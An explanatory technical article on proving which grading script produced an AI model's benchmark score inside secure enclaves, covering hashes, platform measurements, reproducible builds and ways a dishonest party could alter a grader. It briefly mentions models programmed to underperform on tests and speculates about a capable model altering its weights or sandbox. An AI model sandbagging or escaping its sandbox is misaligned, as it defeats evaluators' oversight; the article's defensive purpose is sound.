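# Reproducible builds and code hashes for grading scripts run in secure enclaves

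## What does it mean to attest which grader ran?

A grader is a program that compares an AI model's output with a reference answer and returns a verdict. Its verdicts over a whole test add up to the model's score. To attest a grader is to prove exactly which grading program produced that score to someone who cannot watch the computer run it. Normally anyone who doubts a score can run the program again, but they cannot do this when the test uses secrets from two organisations that do not trust each other.

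The owner of a model under test wants to keep its weights, and often its outputs, private. The evaluator wants to keep the questions and answers out of anyone's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how these aims conflict. An evaluator who tests the model through the owner's online interface reveals the questions in plain text, and has to trust the owner to honor any contract or no-logging promise. Owners guard their weights closely, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. They propose putting both parties' secrets into protected hardware that neither side can look into and letting only the results out, an approach they piloted in 2026 on a Google model.

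If grading also happens inside the enclave, the model's owner never sees the correct answers and the evaluator never sees the model's outputs. Neither can redo the comparison or tell a wrong score from a right one, so both depend entirely on the grading script.

Both also have reasons to tamper with it. High scores help developers sell models, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark. Sometimes a low score is worth more to a developer, because the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The same review covers work showing that developers can program a model to underperform on tests. Changing the grader is a much cheaper way to get either result than changing the model. The evaluator also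 has a stake in the score. A benchmark keeps its standing by staying difficult, and an evaluator might work for a competitor or for an agency that has already called the model dangerous.

Arms control has long involved this problem. A host country declares its nuclear material, and a monitoring party checks the declaration with equipment that must not reveal the host's secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, starts from the requirement that both parties trust the same instrument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to AI treaties, where both sides would verify the evaluation code before it runs inside protected hardware. It also warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

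### How small a change moves a score

A dishonest grader can change a score without marking every answer correct, for example by changing how it finds the final answer in each response. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had one model answer the 1,319 questions of a school mathematics test, then scored the same saved responses with three rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, while taking only a number that follows a particular marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "the answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

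The loose rule is bad enough that somebody would probably notice. The other two are more worrying because both look reasonable, yet they differ by 33 questions. Small differences like this can matter a lot on a crowded leaderboard. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that many models gained 200 places or more when Hugging Face, which hosts a large public ranking of language models, replaced the component that reads mathematical answers.

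Many graders accept a number *x* if it is within a relative tolerance *t* of the reference answer *k*, meaning |*x* − *k*| ≤ *t*·|*k*|. An answer that is off by one therefore passes once |*k*| reaches 1/*t*. If *t* is one in ten thousand, 10,001 counts as correct when the answer is 10,000. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a grader with this tolerance on 1,287 off-by-one answers. It rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted the rest, which made up 16% of the total. Changing one character in the source code, from `1e-6` to `1e-4`, lowers the threshold for accepting off-by-one answers from a million to 10,000.

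A full description of a grader has to include its settings as well as the library it uses, because even settings that nobody would call tampering can change its results. Xin ran one popular answer-checking library in two configurations, one set to read LaTeX (the notation mathematicians use for typesetting) and the other set to read plain expressions. On pairs of answers that were equivalent by construction, the two configurations disagreed 49.9% of the time. Real models do not produce such variants at the rates in Xin's test, so a real score would not necessarily move by half.

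### Hashes, enclaves and builds

Pinning down a grader to the last character takes a few tools from computer security.

A **hash** is a short string of fixed length, computed from a file of any size. The *hash function* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, compares it to a fingerprint. The comparison fits because nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a hash chosen in advance, or find two different files with the same hash. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same grader by comparing hashes.

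An **enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine and from the people who own and run it. Some designs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single process. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

The **measurement** is a hash that the hardware computes over the enclave's initial code and data. (Some chips spread it over several registers.) **Remote attestation** is how the enclave proves its measurement to someone elsewhere. The chip puts the measurement into an attestation report and signs the report with a key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the key. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with a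 **reference value**, the measurement they expect.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness from trust in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard vocabulary for attestation. Trustworthiness is a quality of a system for which there can be evidence, while trust is a choice that somebody makes. An attestation report is evidence, but the two parties still have to choose to trust the company that made the chip.

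The last term is **reproducible build**. People write and read source code, but a computer loads a file that programs called build tools make from it. *Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the file bit for bit. Ordinary builds tend to fail this test for mundane reasons, such as a timestamp stored in the file.

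### The chain from source to signature

Each party reads the source, builds the file from it, and works out the measurement that file should give. The enclave loads the file, the hardware measures it, and the chip signs a report containing the measurement. If the signed measurement matches the one each party worked out, the enclave loaded the program they read.

Papers on enclaves divide the path from source code to running system in different ways. *Dstack* (2025), which describes a system for running software containers in enclaves, separates source review, build integrity and attestation at run time. Poll and Meyer, in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, go from source code to rebuilt files, then to reference values, then to the deployed system. Both accounts follow the same order, and in both, attestation alone covers only the end of the path.

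Without a signed report, there is no evidence of which grader ran, because the expected measurement isn't secret and a host could run any program and send back the right string. A signature from the chip's key prevents this, provided the report is also fresh. Trask and colleagues have each party send a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can replay an old one. The report must also be tied to the score, because otherwise a host could send a genuine report with an invented score. The program in the enclave can tie them together by putting a hash of the score, or of a key that signs the score, in a small field of the attestation report that it can fill.

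The measurement ties the signature to a particular program. Without it, the signature would show only that a genuine chip was running somewhere, which doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know about a grader's tolerance.

The built file is the link that people most often leave out, and its absence is hard to see. Suppose the model owner publishes the grader's source, launches an enclave and announces the measurement to expect. The evaluator reads the source, checks the report and finds a valid signature over the announced value. The owner could still have built the file from different source code with a looser tolerance and announced that file's measurement. Without reproducible builds, as Trask and colleagues put it, a user learns that the enclave runs "some fixed software, but not which software". The evaluator can tell that the program stayed the same from one session to the next, but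 not which tolerance it used. According to *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* by Trail of Bits, a security company that tried to rebuild several real enclaves, the evaluator can then only trust somebody else who has confirmed the program or audit the machine code.

This gap is normal. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 enclave projects and found that 91% could not be reproduced. Most of these could not even be tested, because 88 of the 115 lacked public source code, a reference to compare a rebuild against, or both.

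Two parties could build the same file from source that neither has read, and agree on every hash, without knowing what the program does. It might mark an answer correct whenever a certain phrase appears, or it might leak data. The enclave keeps outsiders from reading its memory, but as Trail of Bits points out, nothing stops the code inside from sending data out. Leaking may well be the worse danger for a grader that holds one side's outputs and the other side's answers.

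### A Python grader and its parts

Suppose a grader for mathematics questions, written in Python, searches a model's response for the final answer. If the answer matches the key character for character, the verdict is "correct". If not, the grader tries to read both as numbers and checks whether they agree within a tolerance. If that fails too, it passes both to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, which can determine that *x*(*x* + 1) and *x*² + *x* are equivalent. The grader that accepted 10,001 in Xin's test uses the same three steps.

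The script itself might fit on a page. What decides the verdict is a good deal larger:

| Part | What it contributes | How a change there could alter a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The order of the steps and the handling of errors | An answer that SymPy cannot read counts as wrong, or drops out of the total |
| Settings | The tolerance, the rule for finding the answer, time limits | 10,001 passes for 10,000 |
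| Libraries | SymPy and the parsing components it needs | A new version reads the same expression differently |
| Interpreter | The Python program that executes the script | A doctored copy treats two unequal strings as equal |
| Operating system | Files, memory, the clock | The script asks for one settings file and receives another |

The row on libraries describes a real problem. Xin pinned the version of one parsing component, the ANTLR4 runtime, because its behaviour differs between versions. Honest mistakes are less likely in the bottom two rows, but a cheat who expects the other side to read the script closely would look there first. Trask and colleagues count everything from the firmware up to the application as the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave properly for the guarantee to hold, because a flaw in any layer can undo the rest.

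Python also changes what "built file" means, because a Python script doesn't have to be compiled before it runs. The file to build and hash is an image that contains the script, its settings, the libraries, the interpreter and the operating system. A hash of the script alone would not cover four rows of the table.

### Identity, repeatability, correctness

If the whole chain holds and both parties accept that this exact image was running when the score came out, they have established the grader's *identity*. Two further claims do not follow from this, though it is easy to assume they do.

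*Repeatability* is the claim that the grader is deterministic, meaning it returns the same verdict every time it runs on the same inputs. The word "reproducible" can be confusing here, because a reproducible build guarantees only that the file is the same, not that it behaves the same way each time it runs. For example, a grader that counts time-outs as wrong answers could fail a correct answer on a busy machine and pass it on an idle one, even though every hash is unchanged. Xin allowed each check five seconds and recorded time-outs as a separate outcome.

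*Correctness* is the claim that the verdicts are right. A grader can be perfectly repeatable without being correct. The grader that mistakes 10,001 for 10,000 does so every time. Wilde and colleagues make the general point that attesting an enclave gives no assurance that its application code deserves trust. Verma's experiment illustrates how hard that is to judge, even with the source code available. All three of its rules for finding an answer were short, plausible and open to inspection, but Verma does not say that any of them is the right one for mathematical answers in general.

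Another limit is that the attestation covers only the grader. In another of Verma's runs, with the same grading rule, the score on the same mathematics test rose from 0.08% to 93.18% when the model could write up to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) instead of eight. An owner who wanted a low score could cut the responses short before they reached the grader, and the grader's attestation would still pass verification.

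Evidence that the grader is correct has to come from people who read it and test it on answers whose verdicts they already know. They can do this openly before the session starts, using examples that aren't secret. Attestation then shows that the program they tested is the one that did the grading in the secret run, so both sides can apply the test results to that run.

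## What does an enclave's measurement cover when the grader is a script?

An enclave's measurement covers the memory the enclave starts with. This usually includes a compiled program but often not a Python script, because the interpreter reads the script from a file after the enclave starts. Two grading scripts with different tolerances can then produce the same measurement. How the parties can tell them apart depends partly on the platform, since each platform hashes slightly different things and only some let software record more hashes later.

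### How each platform forms its measurement

Intel's SGX loads an enclave one page (a small block of memory) at a time. The enclave's measurement, MRENCLAVE, is a running hash of the initial pages in the order they load, as Imamura (2026) explains in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*. Anyone with the source code can compute MRENCLAVE without an SGX chip, according to the *Background* notes for auditee, a tool that checks enclaves against their source. The enclave's program can fill a 64-byte field in the attestation report, called report data.

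Intel (2025) specifies MRTD, the launch measurement of a TDX-protected virtual machine, as a 48-byte SHA-384 hash of the steps that build the machine. When the host adds a page, the page's address goes into the hash. A separate command adds the page's contents to the hash, 256 bytes at a time. The host may skip this command for pages that the machine's own code will wipe before use, but skipping it for any other page would make MRTD differ from the value the parties expect. After the host issues a final command, nothing more can enter MRTD.

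TDX also has four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which start at zero and can be updated by software inside the machine. Intel expects the machine's firmware to use them during start-up. The starting memory may hold little more than that firmware, in which case only these registers would contain measurements of the operating system and the Python interpreter.

AMD's SEV-SNP builds its launch digest page by page. For each 4 KB page, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the firmware computes a new digest by hashing together the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. For pages of the type "unmeasured", the firmware uses zeros in place of the contents hash, so the digest depends on the page's address but not on its contents.

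In Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, measures the enclave and signs the result. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers, called PCRs. PCR0 covers the whole image file, PCR1 the Linux kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the application. PCR3 and PCR4 identify the access role of the server that launched the enclave and the server itself, and PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image. AWS owns both the signing key and the machines, so the parties have to trust it completely, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns. With SGX, the parties divide that trust between Intel and the company that runs the servers.

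Google's Confidential Space starts a virtual machine from an operating-system image that Google publishes, and that machine runs a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs. Google checks the evidence from the machine and signs a token. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the container's image digest, a hash that identifies the package, among the token's contents. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* suggests that several parties can agree on a program by requiring this digest before they release their data. Using Confidential Space adds Google to the companies they have to trust.

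| Platform | What the launch value covers | Where software can put later hashes |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | First pages of the enclave (MRENCLAVE) | Report data |
| TDX | Starting memory of the virtual machine (MRTD) | Four run-time registers, report data |
| SEV-SNP | Starting memory of the virtual machine (launch digest) | Report data |
| Nitro Enclaves | Image file (PCR0, PCR1, PCR2) | Further registers, a user-data field |
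| Confidential Space | Container package (image digest) | Up to six nonces, which the token repeats |

A matching hash gives little assurance if the enclave is running in debug mode, which weakens its protection against the host. A Nitro enclave in debug mode is easy to notice because it reports registers full of zeros. TDX reports the debug setting in a separate field, so a verifier who checks only MRTD could miss it. Confidential Space also reports it separately, and NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the service, warned that an access policy that doesn't check for the production image could grant access to a program running on a debug image.

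### Adding a file to a register

Software can't overwrite a TDX run-time register. It can only extend it, which means hashing the old value together with the new digest:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new digest)

The symbol ‖ means that the second string follows directly after the first. Suppose measured code in the enclave records two files, the script `grader.py` and then `settings.json`, which holds the tolerance. The register goes through three values:

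```
R0 = 48 zero bytes
R1 = SHA-384(R0 ‖ SHA-384(grader.py))
R2 = SHA-384(R1 ‖ SHA-384(settings.json))
```

An evaluator who has both files can repeat the calculation on a laptop and compare the result with R2 in the signed report. If the model owner changes the tolerance from `1e-6` to `1e-4`, R1 stays the same but R2 changes. R2 also changes if the enclave records the files in the opposite order.

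Once a file's hash has gone into the register, nobody can take it back out. To hide a dishonest script that has already been measured, someone would need a further digest that brings the register to the value for the honest script, and finding one is infeasible. The evaluator can't tell from R2 alone which files went into it, so enclaves usually send a log of the digests as well. The log needs no protection of its own, because the evaluator replays it through the formula and a false log won't give R2.

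Nitro's launch registers use this formula once, starting from 48 zero bytes. For PCR0, the new digest is a hash of the kernel, its command line and the ramdisks (archives of files), all joined end to end. Trail of Bits found that nothing marks where one part stops, so somebody could move bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 too. Both would change, because, of the two, only PCR1 covers the first ramdisk and only PCR2 covers the others.

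### Three ways to cover the script

If an enclave's image contains Python, SymPy and a small loader that fetches `grader.py` over the network and runs it, the launch measurement covers those three components but not `grader.py`. The measurement would be the same even if the script accepted 10,001 for 10,000 or marked every answer correct.

Trask and colleagues used this design in a pilot on a Google model. The enclave started with a container for PySyft, a program for computing on data that its users can't see. Each party then uploaded its code and data into the running enclave, and PySyft ran the code only after both had approved it. Each party had requested the signed hash at launch, before any of these uploads. They could use it to check that PySyft would enforce their approvals, but not to identify the evaluation code.

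The simplest remedy is to build the script into the image. This is normally how Nitro works, because the image includes every file from the container that the developer supplies. On Confidential Space, the container's digest also covers a script built into the container. However, even correcting a typo in the script changes the measurement, so both parties have to rebuild the image and compare hashes again. That is arguably good for two rivals who have agreed on one grader for one test, but it would be a nuisance for a service that runs hundreds of different graders.

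A manifest, which lists the files that the enclave may open and a hash for each, is more flexible. The launch measurement covers the manifest. When the program opens a file, measured code hashes it and refuses it if the hash doesn't match. Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX enclaves, works this way. Imamura describes a similar arrangement for confidential containers, where a policy lists the permitted container images and the attestation report includes a digest covering the policy.

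With a manifest, the interpreter and libraries can stay on the host's disk, because the enclave will detect any changes the host makes to them. But this protects only the files the manifest lists. If the manifest also lets Python load any file from some folder, a cheat can put a doctored library there. An evaluator therefore needs to read the manifest as carefully as the script, looking above all for such exceptions.

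In the last option, a measured loader hashes the script at run time, records the hash, and then starts the script. This suits systems like PySyft, where nobody knows at launch which script will run. The evaluator makes two comparisons, one for the loader and one for the script.

If a loader hashes a grading script and then has Python reopen the file, the host can swap the file in between. The loader should read the file once, into protected memory, and run the copy it hashed. The script must not hash itself, either. In a prototype that Imamura built, each Python script hashed its own file and put the result in a register that ordinary software could reset. Imamura points out that even a valid signature over such a register doesn't show that the hash came from the script that was running, because a malicious script could record the legitimate script's hash. The paper recommends using a register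 that outsiders can't reset and leaving the hashing to a trusted component such as IMA, the part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as the system loads them.

Where the loader puts the hash also matters. On TDX, it can extend a register with the hash before the script starts, and the script can't undo that. Nitro also has registers that programs can extend, although the hypervisor reserves the first 16. SGX and SEV-SNP each report a single measurement, as Wilde and colleagues note, so on those platforms the hash has to go into the report data. Whoever requests a report chooses what that field contains. If the script can request reports, it can put the honest script's hash in one, and the chip will sign it. The loader therefore has to keep the script from accessing the attestation interface at all.

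When rivals have agreed on a single script, building it into the image seems best because this leaves the least extra code to trust.

### Settings, arguments and other small files

A measurement that covers only the script misses anything outside it that can change the verdict. The tolerance might come from a command-line argument, as in `python grader.py --tolerance 1e-4`, or from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The rule for finding the final answer might be in a separate file as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Verma's three rules could be three versions of that file, each used with the same script. If the grader is a language model, its prompt file contains most of what anybody would want to check.

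Environment variables can also change which code a script loads. `PYTHONPATH`, for example, gives Python extra places to look for libraries. Whoever controls it may be able to substitute a different copy of SymPy, even though the original in the image is unchanged and its hash still matches.

By default, Nitro's build tool stores the start command and environment variables from the container's build file inside the image, where PCR0 and PCR2 cover them. PCR0 and PCR1 cover the kernel's command line. The image file also has a metadata section that no register covers, and Trail of Bits advises against relying on anything in it.

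Confidential Space needs more care because the operator who launches the container can replace its command or environment variables. The image digest stays the same, since the package hasn't changed, but the token reports the replacements separately, along with the full list of arguments. A policy that checks only the digest would therefore accept the agreed grader running with a different tolerance. Google's documentation describes how a policy can prevent this by requiring either that there are no overrides or that they match an exact list. The policy should also identify the container by its digest and not only by its location, because a location ending in a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different package.

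TDX has fields for identifying a configuration, such as MRCONFIGID and MROWNERCONFIG. The host fills them in before launch, and the hardware reports whatever the host wrote. A hash of the settings in one of these fields therefore shows which settings were used only if measured code inside the virtual machine hashes the settings it received and stops if the two hashes don't match.

A cautious design keeps all settings in the image and has the grader reject arguments. If some settings must arrive later, the loader can record them as it recorded `settings.json` in the worked example. The secret answers and the model's outputs do not belong in the image, and the parties bind them to the report separately, during the session.

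### Who signed it is the wrong question

Most platforms can also report who signed an enclave. SGX derives a value called MRSIGNER from the developer's public key, Nitro has PCR8, and Confidential Space tokens can list the signatures on a container. Checking the signer is much less work than checking the code, because the signer doesn't change with every new version. AWS recommends PCR8 for this reason, noting that access rules based on it still work when the image changes.

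That suits a company whose servers need to accept its own updates, but it defeats the purpose between rivals. If the model owner builds and signs the grader and the evaluator checks only the signature, the owner can loosen the tolerance, sign the new version, and pass the check. The evaluator learns only that the owner approved the grader, which was never in doubt. Trail of Bits raises a similar problem with a sample key exchange in Intel's SGX development kit. The sample assumes that users trust the enclave's signer, so it is unsuitable when they don't trust the author.

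Requiring both parties to sign would be better, since neither could then approve a new version alone. But if both had signed an early version before one of them found a bug in it, those signatures would still pass. Comparing the code measurement with one agreed value rules out the early version too. Signatures can still be a useful extra check, for example to show which engineer released the image.

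### What can change after the hash

A load-time hash shows which bytes the enclave loaded, but not whether they changed afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with a remote-login service and no firewall. An administrator could log in and edit the code after the enclave had given out its signed hash, and the hash would stay the same. Because the login service is part of the measured image, a reviewer can find it and refuse to take part until somebody removes it. A reviewer can do the same for any feature that lets the grader update itself.

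The same paper is too optimistic when it speculates that if a more capable model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the software around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That does not follow from how these platforms take measurements. On TDX, MRTD is final before the machine runs its first instruction, and the run-time registers change only when software inside extends them. An altered grader would keep getting reports with the expected values, unless another measured program kept checking it in memory and could stop it.

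A model's owner can change how a grader behaves without logging in if the grader executes text from the model's answers. Python can execute text as code, and some tools that convert text into formulas do this internally. If a grader passes an answer to such a tool, and the answer contains instructions where a number should be, those instructions run with the grader's privileges. They might change how the grader compares later answers or copy the reference answers into its results. Every hash would still match, because the files are the ones both parties approved.

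The grader should therefore treat model outputs only as data. A parser that accepts only digits, operators and a short list of function names is enough for most mathematical answers.

Programming tests are harder because the grader usually has to run the model's code. It should run that code in a separate process or virtual machine that can't connect to the network, read the hidden answers, request attestation reports, or write verdicts. This isolated environment should return only the program's printed output, which the grader then compares with the hidden answers outside it. The code that sets up the isolation can affect the score as much as the comparison code can, so the measurement has to cover both.

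## How do two parties build the same grader and get the same hash?

Two parties who agree on every line of a grader's source can still get different measurements, because build tools write details of the machine and the time into the files they make. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 public projects that had a Dockerfile, the usual recipe for a container image, and 1,123 of them built successfully. Solarin built each of those twice with the same tools, and 30 (2.7%) gave the same image both times. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 match, but the remaining 78.7% still differed. Both builds ran on the same platform, so two companies with different machines would presumably get matching images less often.

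A grader is easier to reproduce than most of these projects because it is small and the parties can write its recipe with matching hashes in mind. The recipe below builds the Python grader described earlier (`grader.py`, its settings file and SymPy) to run in a Nitro enclave.

### Fixing the source

Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, gives each saved version (a commit) a hash that covers every file in it. The parties should identify the source by that full hash rather than by a branch name or a tag such as "v1.0", because whoever controls the repository can move a branch or tag to another commit.

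It is also easy to choose the wrong commit. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, used two automatic tools to rebuild thousands of Python packages. For version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, one tool chose the commit that started the release process instead of the later one that updated the version number. The build succeeded but produced version 1.5.1.

Even the right commit can give different files on two machines. Windows traditionally ends a line of text with two characters and Linux with one, and Git can convert between them when it copies files out of a repository. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a format for publishing claims with their evidence, in which each bundle lists the SHA-256 hashes of its files. An outside auditor found that a default Git for Windows checkout rewrote the text files with Windows line endings, so a genuine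 bundle no longer matched its own hashes. The auditor fixed this by changing `.gitattributes`, a file in the repository that controls such conversions, and adding a test.

The line `* -text` in the grader's `.gitattributes` file stops Git from converting line endings. Without it, an evaluator on Windows could get a different hash for `grader.py` and suspect the model owner of tampering.

### Locking the dependencies

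SymPy needs another library, mpmath, for its arithmetic, and it needs the ANTLR4 runtime to read LaTeX. The recipe has to list all three, even if `grader.py` mentions only SymPy. Python's standard installer, pip, accepts a list like this:

```
sympy==1.13.3 --hash=sha256:<hash>
mpmath==1.3.0 --hash=sha256:<hash>
antlr4-python3-runtime==4.11.1 --hash=sha256:<hash>
```

If the parties listed only version numbers, they would have to trust the server they download from. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, doesn't let a package change without a new version number, according to Debian's copy of pip's documentation, but a company's internal mirror might. If the parties also list hashes, pip rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. pip's *Secure installs* calls this mode all-or-nothing, because a hash for one package makes pip require hashes for all of them. pip will therefore stop the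 build if the list leaves out a dependency such as mpmath. The same page recommends accepting only wheels, which are ready-built packages, because installing a source package can run arbitrary code.

A wheel that contains only Python is an archive of readable source, so the parties can inspect what they install. Compiled libraries are harder to inspect. SymPy, for example, uses a compiled library called gmpy2 to speed up its arithmetic if gmpy2 is installed. The parties could lock its hash too, but they would be agreeing on machine code that neither of them can easily read. SymPy works without gmpy2, so they should leave it out. They should build any compiled library they do need the same way as the grader, with its own fixed source and compiler.

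Locking a package to a hash ensures that both parties install the same file, but not that the file is safe. In 2024, attackers hijacked the automated release process of ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the wheels on PyPI. In the torchtriton attack of 2022, an attacker reached users of PyTorch's test releases by exploiting the way installers choose between PyPI and private indexes. Two rivals who had locked the same compromised wheel would both have built it into their graders and still got matching hashes.

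Rebuilding a wheel from the project's public source can expose this kind of tampering, but it produces many false alarms. Dietrich and White tried it on 10,449 releases of popular pure-Python packages. Their two tools built 68.0% and 56.5% of the releases, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt wheels were identical to the published ones. Most of the variation came from metadata, such as a line naming the version of the build tool. Any such change also alters the file in the wheel that lists the hashes of the others. After setting aside harmless differences, Dietrich and White could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the wheels rebuilt from matching source were equivalent to the originals.

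Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues got a more encouraging result from 4,000 PyPI packages in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*. Very few were reproducible at first, but almost all became so after changes to the packaging tools or their settings. However, they compared their own builds with each other, which would not catch a poisoned wheel. Dietrich and White did the harder comparison that would, checking their builds against wheels the maintainers had published, and so had to infer how the maintainers had built them. snarky.ca's *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* points out that Python still has no defined way to do reproducible builds. With only three packages to check, the parties may find it quicker to compare the files in each wheel with the project's repository.

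### Keeping copies and building offline

Build recipes can soon stop working. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 container builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built, and none produced the original image hash. Of the 3,620 original images whose storage location was known, 2,079 were no longer available.

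A dispute about a score could easily come up after two years, so each party should keep its own archive of the wheels, the base image and the build tools.

The base image is the ready-made system a Dockerfile starts from, here a small Linux installation with Python. The recipe should name it by digest, as in `python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>`, because the tag before the `@` can later point to a different image. The digest guarantees that both parties start from the same bytes, but not that those bytes came from any particular source. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile, two of the five layers differed from the official ones.

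Who supplied the image also matters. Trail of Bits found that MobileCoin, a cryptocurrency project, gave users a prebuilt image for rebuilding its enclave. Such images can be hundreds of megabytes and are hard to audit, so anyone who used it essentially had to trust MobileCoin. A rival should insist on a public image that the other side didn't make.

Linux packages need similar care. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security*, a worked example of a reproducible Nitro enclave, pins each package to an exact version. But the build still downloads them from a live server, which may later drop those versions. Debian keeps dated snapshots of its archive, and Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* links to a script that makes the installer use them. The example grader can avoid the problem because it needs only the base image and three wheels.

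Even if a recipe pins everything it names, the build can change if its commands download something else. Monzo, a British bank that uses Nitro enclaves for sensitive work, describes this problem in *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves*. It had pinned its base images and packages and was getting consistent measurements, but a build step could still fetch a file that might be different next time. Monzo therefore moved to a system that builds offline. The safe order is to download everything, check the hashes, disconnect, and then build.

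For the grader, the Dockerfile might look like this:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
ENV LC_ALL=C.UTF-8 TZ=UTC PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1
COPY grader.py settings.json requirements.txt /app/
RUN --mount=type=bind,source=wheels,target=/wheels \
    pip install --no-index --find-links=/wheels \
    --require-hashes --no-compile --no-cache-dir \
    -r /app/requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "/app/grader.py"]
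```

`--no-index` stops pip from contacting PyPI, and `--find-links` points it to the folder of saved wheels. The parties should also run the whole build with Docker's `--network=none` option, which blocks network access for every other command as well.

### Removing traces of the machine

With the inputs fixed, any remaining differences come from the build itself. Brousseau's *Remote attestations are useless without reproducible builds* lists many things that can end up in a compiled file, including the user's name, the folder name, the language setting and the number of processor cores. The table covers the ones that matter most for a Python grader.

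| Source of variation | How it enters the image | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Files and archives record when a program wrote them | A fixed date in `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, plus rewriting of file timestamps |
| File order | Programs pack files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sorting the names first |
| Build path | Compilers record the folder they ran in | The same folder on both machines, or a compiler option that replaces the path |
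| Ownership | Archives record user numbers and permissions | Setting both to fixed values |
| Locale and time zone | Sorting and date formats follow the machine's settings | Fixed `LC_ALL` and `TZ` |
| Bytecode caches | Python stores compiled copies of modules, with timestamps | Not writing them, or tying them to a hash of the source |
| Logs and other caches | Installers record what they did and when | Deleting them in the same build step |
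| Machine details | Build scripts record the kernel version or core count | Removing the record, or building in identical virtual machines |
| Randomness | Tools generate random identifiers | A fixed seed |

Many build tools use the date in the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, usually the date of the commit, instead of the current time. But Docker's builder changes the timestamps of files inside the image only if the user also turns on `rewrite-timestamp`, which is off by default because it slows the build.

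Solarin's analysis of images that still differed after this treatment found changed system logs in 43% and changed caches or databases in 37%. Deleting a log in a later step of the Dockerfile doesn't help, because each step adds a layer to the image and the earlier layer still contains the log.

Python's bytecode caches have made builds unreproducible on a much larger scale. Python normally saves a compiled copy of a module when it imports it, and pip does the same when it installs a package. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied packages built with the tool Nix in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025). In a snapshot from June 2020, only 6.01% of the Python packages were reproducible, because an update to pip had changed how it compiled bytecode. By April 2023, 98.28% were reproducible.

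Someone could also use these caches to hide a tampered grader. By default, Python uses a cached copy if the source file's size and timestamp match the ones stored in the cache. Suppose `grader.py` imports its comparison function from another file, and someone compiles that file with a tolerance of `1e-4` instead of `1e-6` and leaves the resulting cache in the image. The two versions of the source are the same length, and the build has set every timestamp to the same value, so Python would run the loose version while both parties read the strict one. Leaving caches out of the image, as the Dockerfile above does for the packages it installs, prevents this.

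Each party can test the recipe before involving the other. The program reprotest, described in *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), builds the same source under deliberately varied conditions, such as a different time zone, user, hostname or file order. This can reveal problems such as a stray hostname before they cause a dispute with a competitor.

### From container to measurement

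The last step turns the container into an enclave image. AWS's worked example builds the container with Kaniko, a tool that can set all timestamps to zero. It then runs version 1.4.2 of `nitro-cli`, AWS's tool for making enclave images, inside another container specified by digest in the recipe. `nitro-cli` prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 as it writes the image, so each party learns the expected measurement without launching an enclave. In the example, PCR0 differs between Intel-type and ARM processors, so the parties must also agree on the processor type.

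Sources disagree about how reliable this route is. Imamura says the standard path from a Dockerfile through `nitro-cli` is generally not reproducible. Monzo found that `nitro-cli` writes the time into the image file, so two builds have different file hashes even when their PCRs should match. The AWS example avoids most of these problems by pinning far more than an ordinary Dockerfile does. The parties can ignore the image file's hash because the enclave reports only the PCRs.

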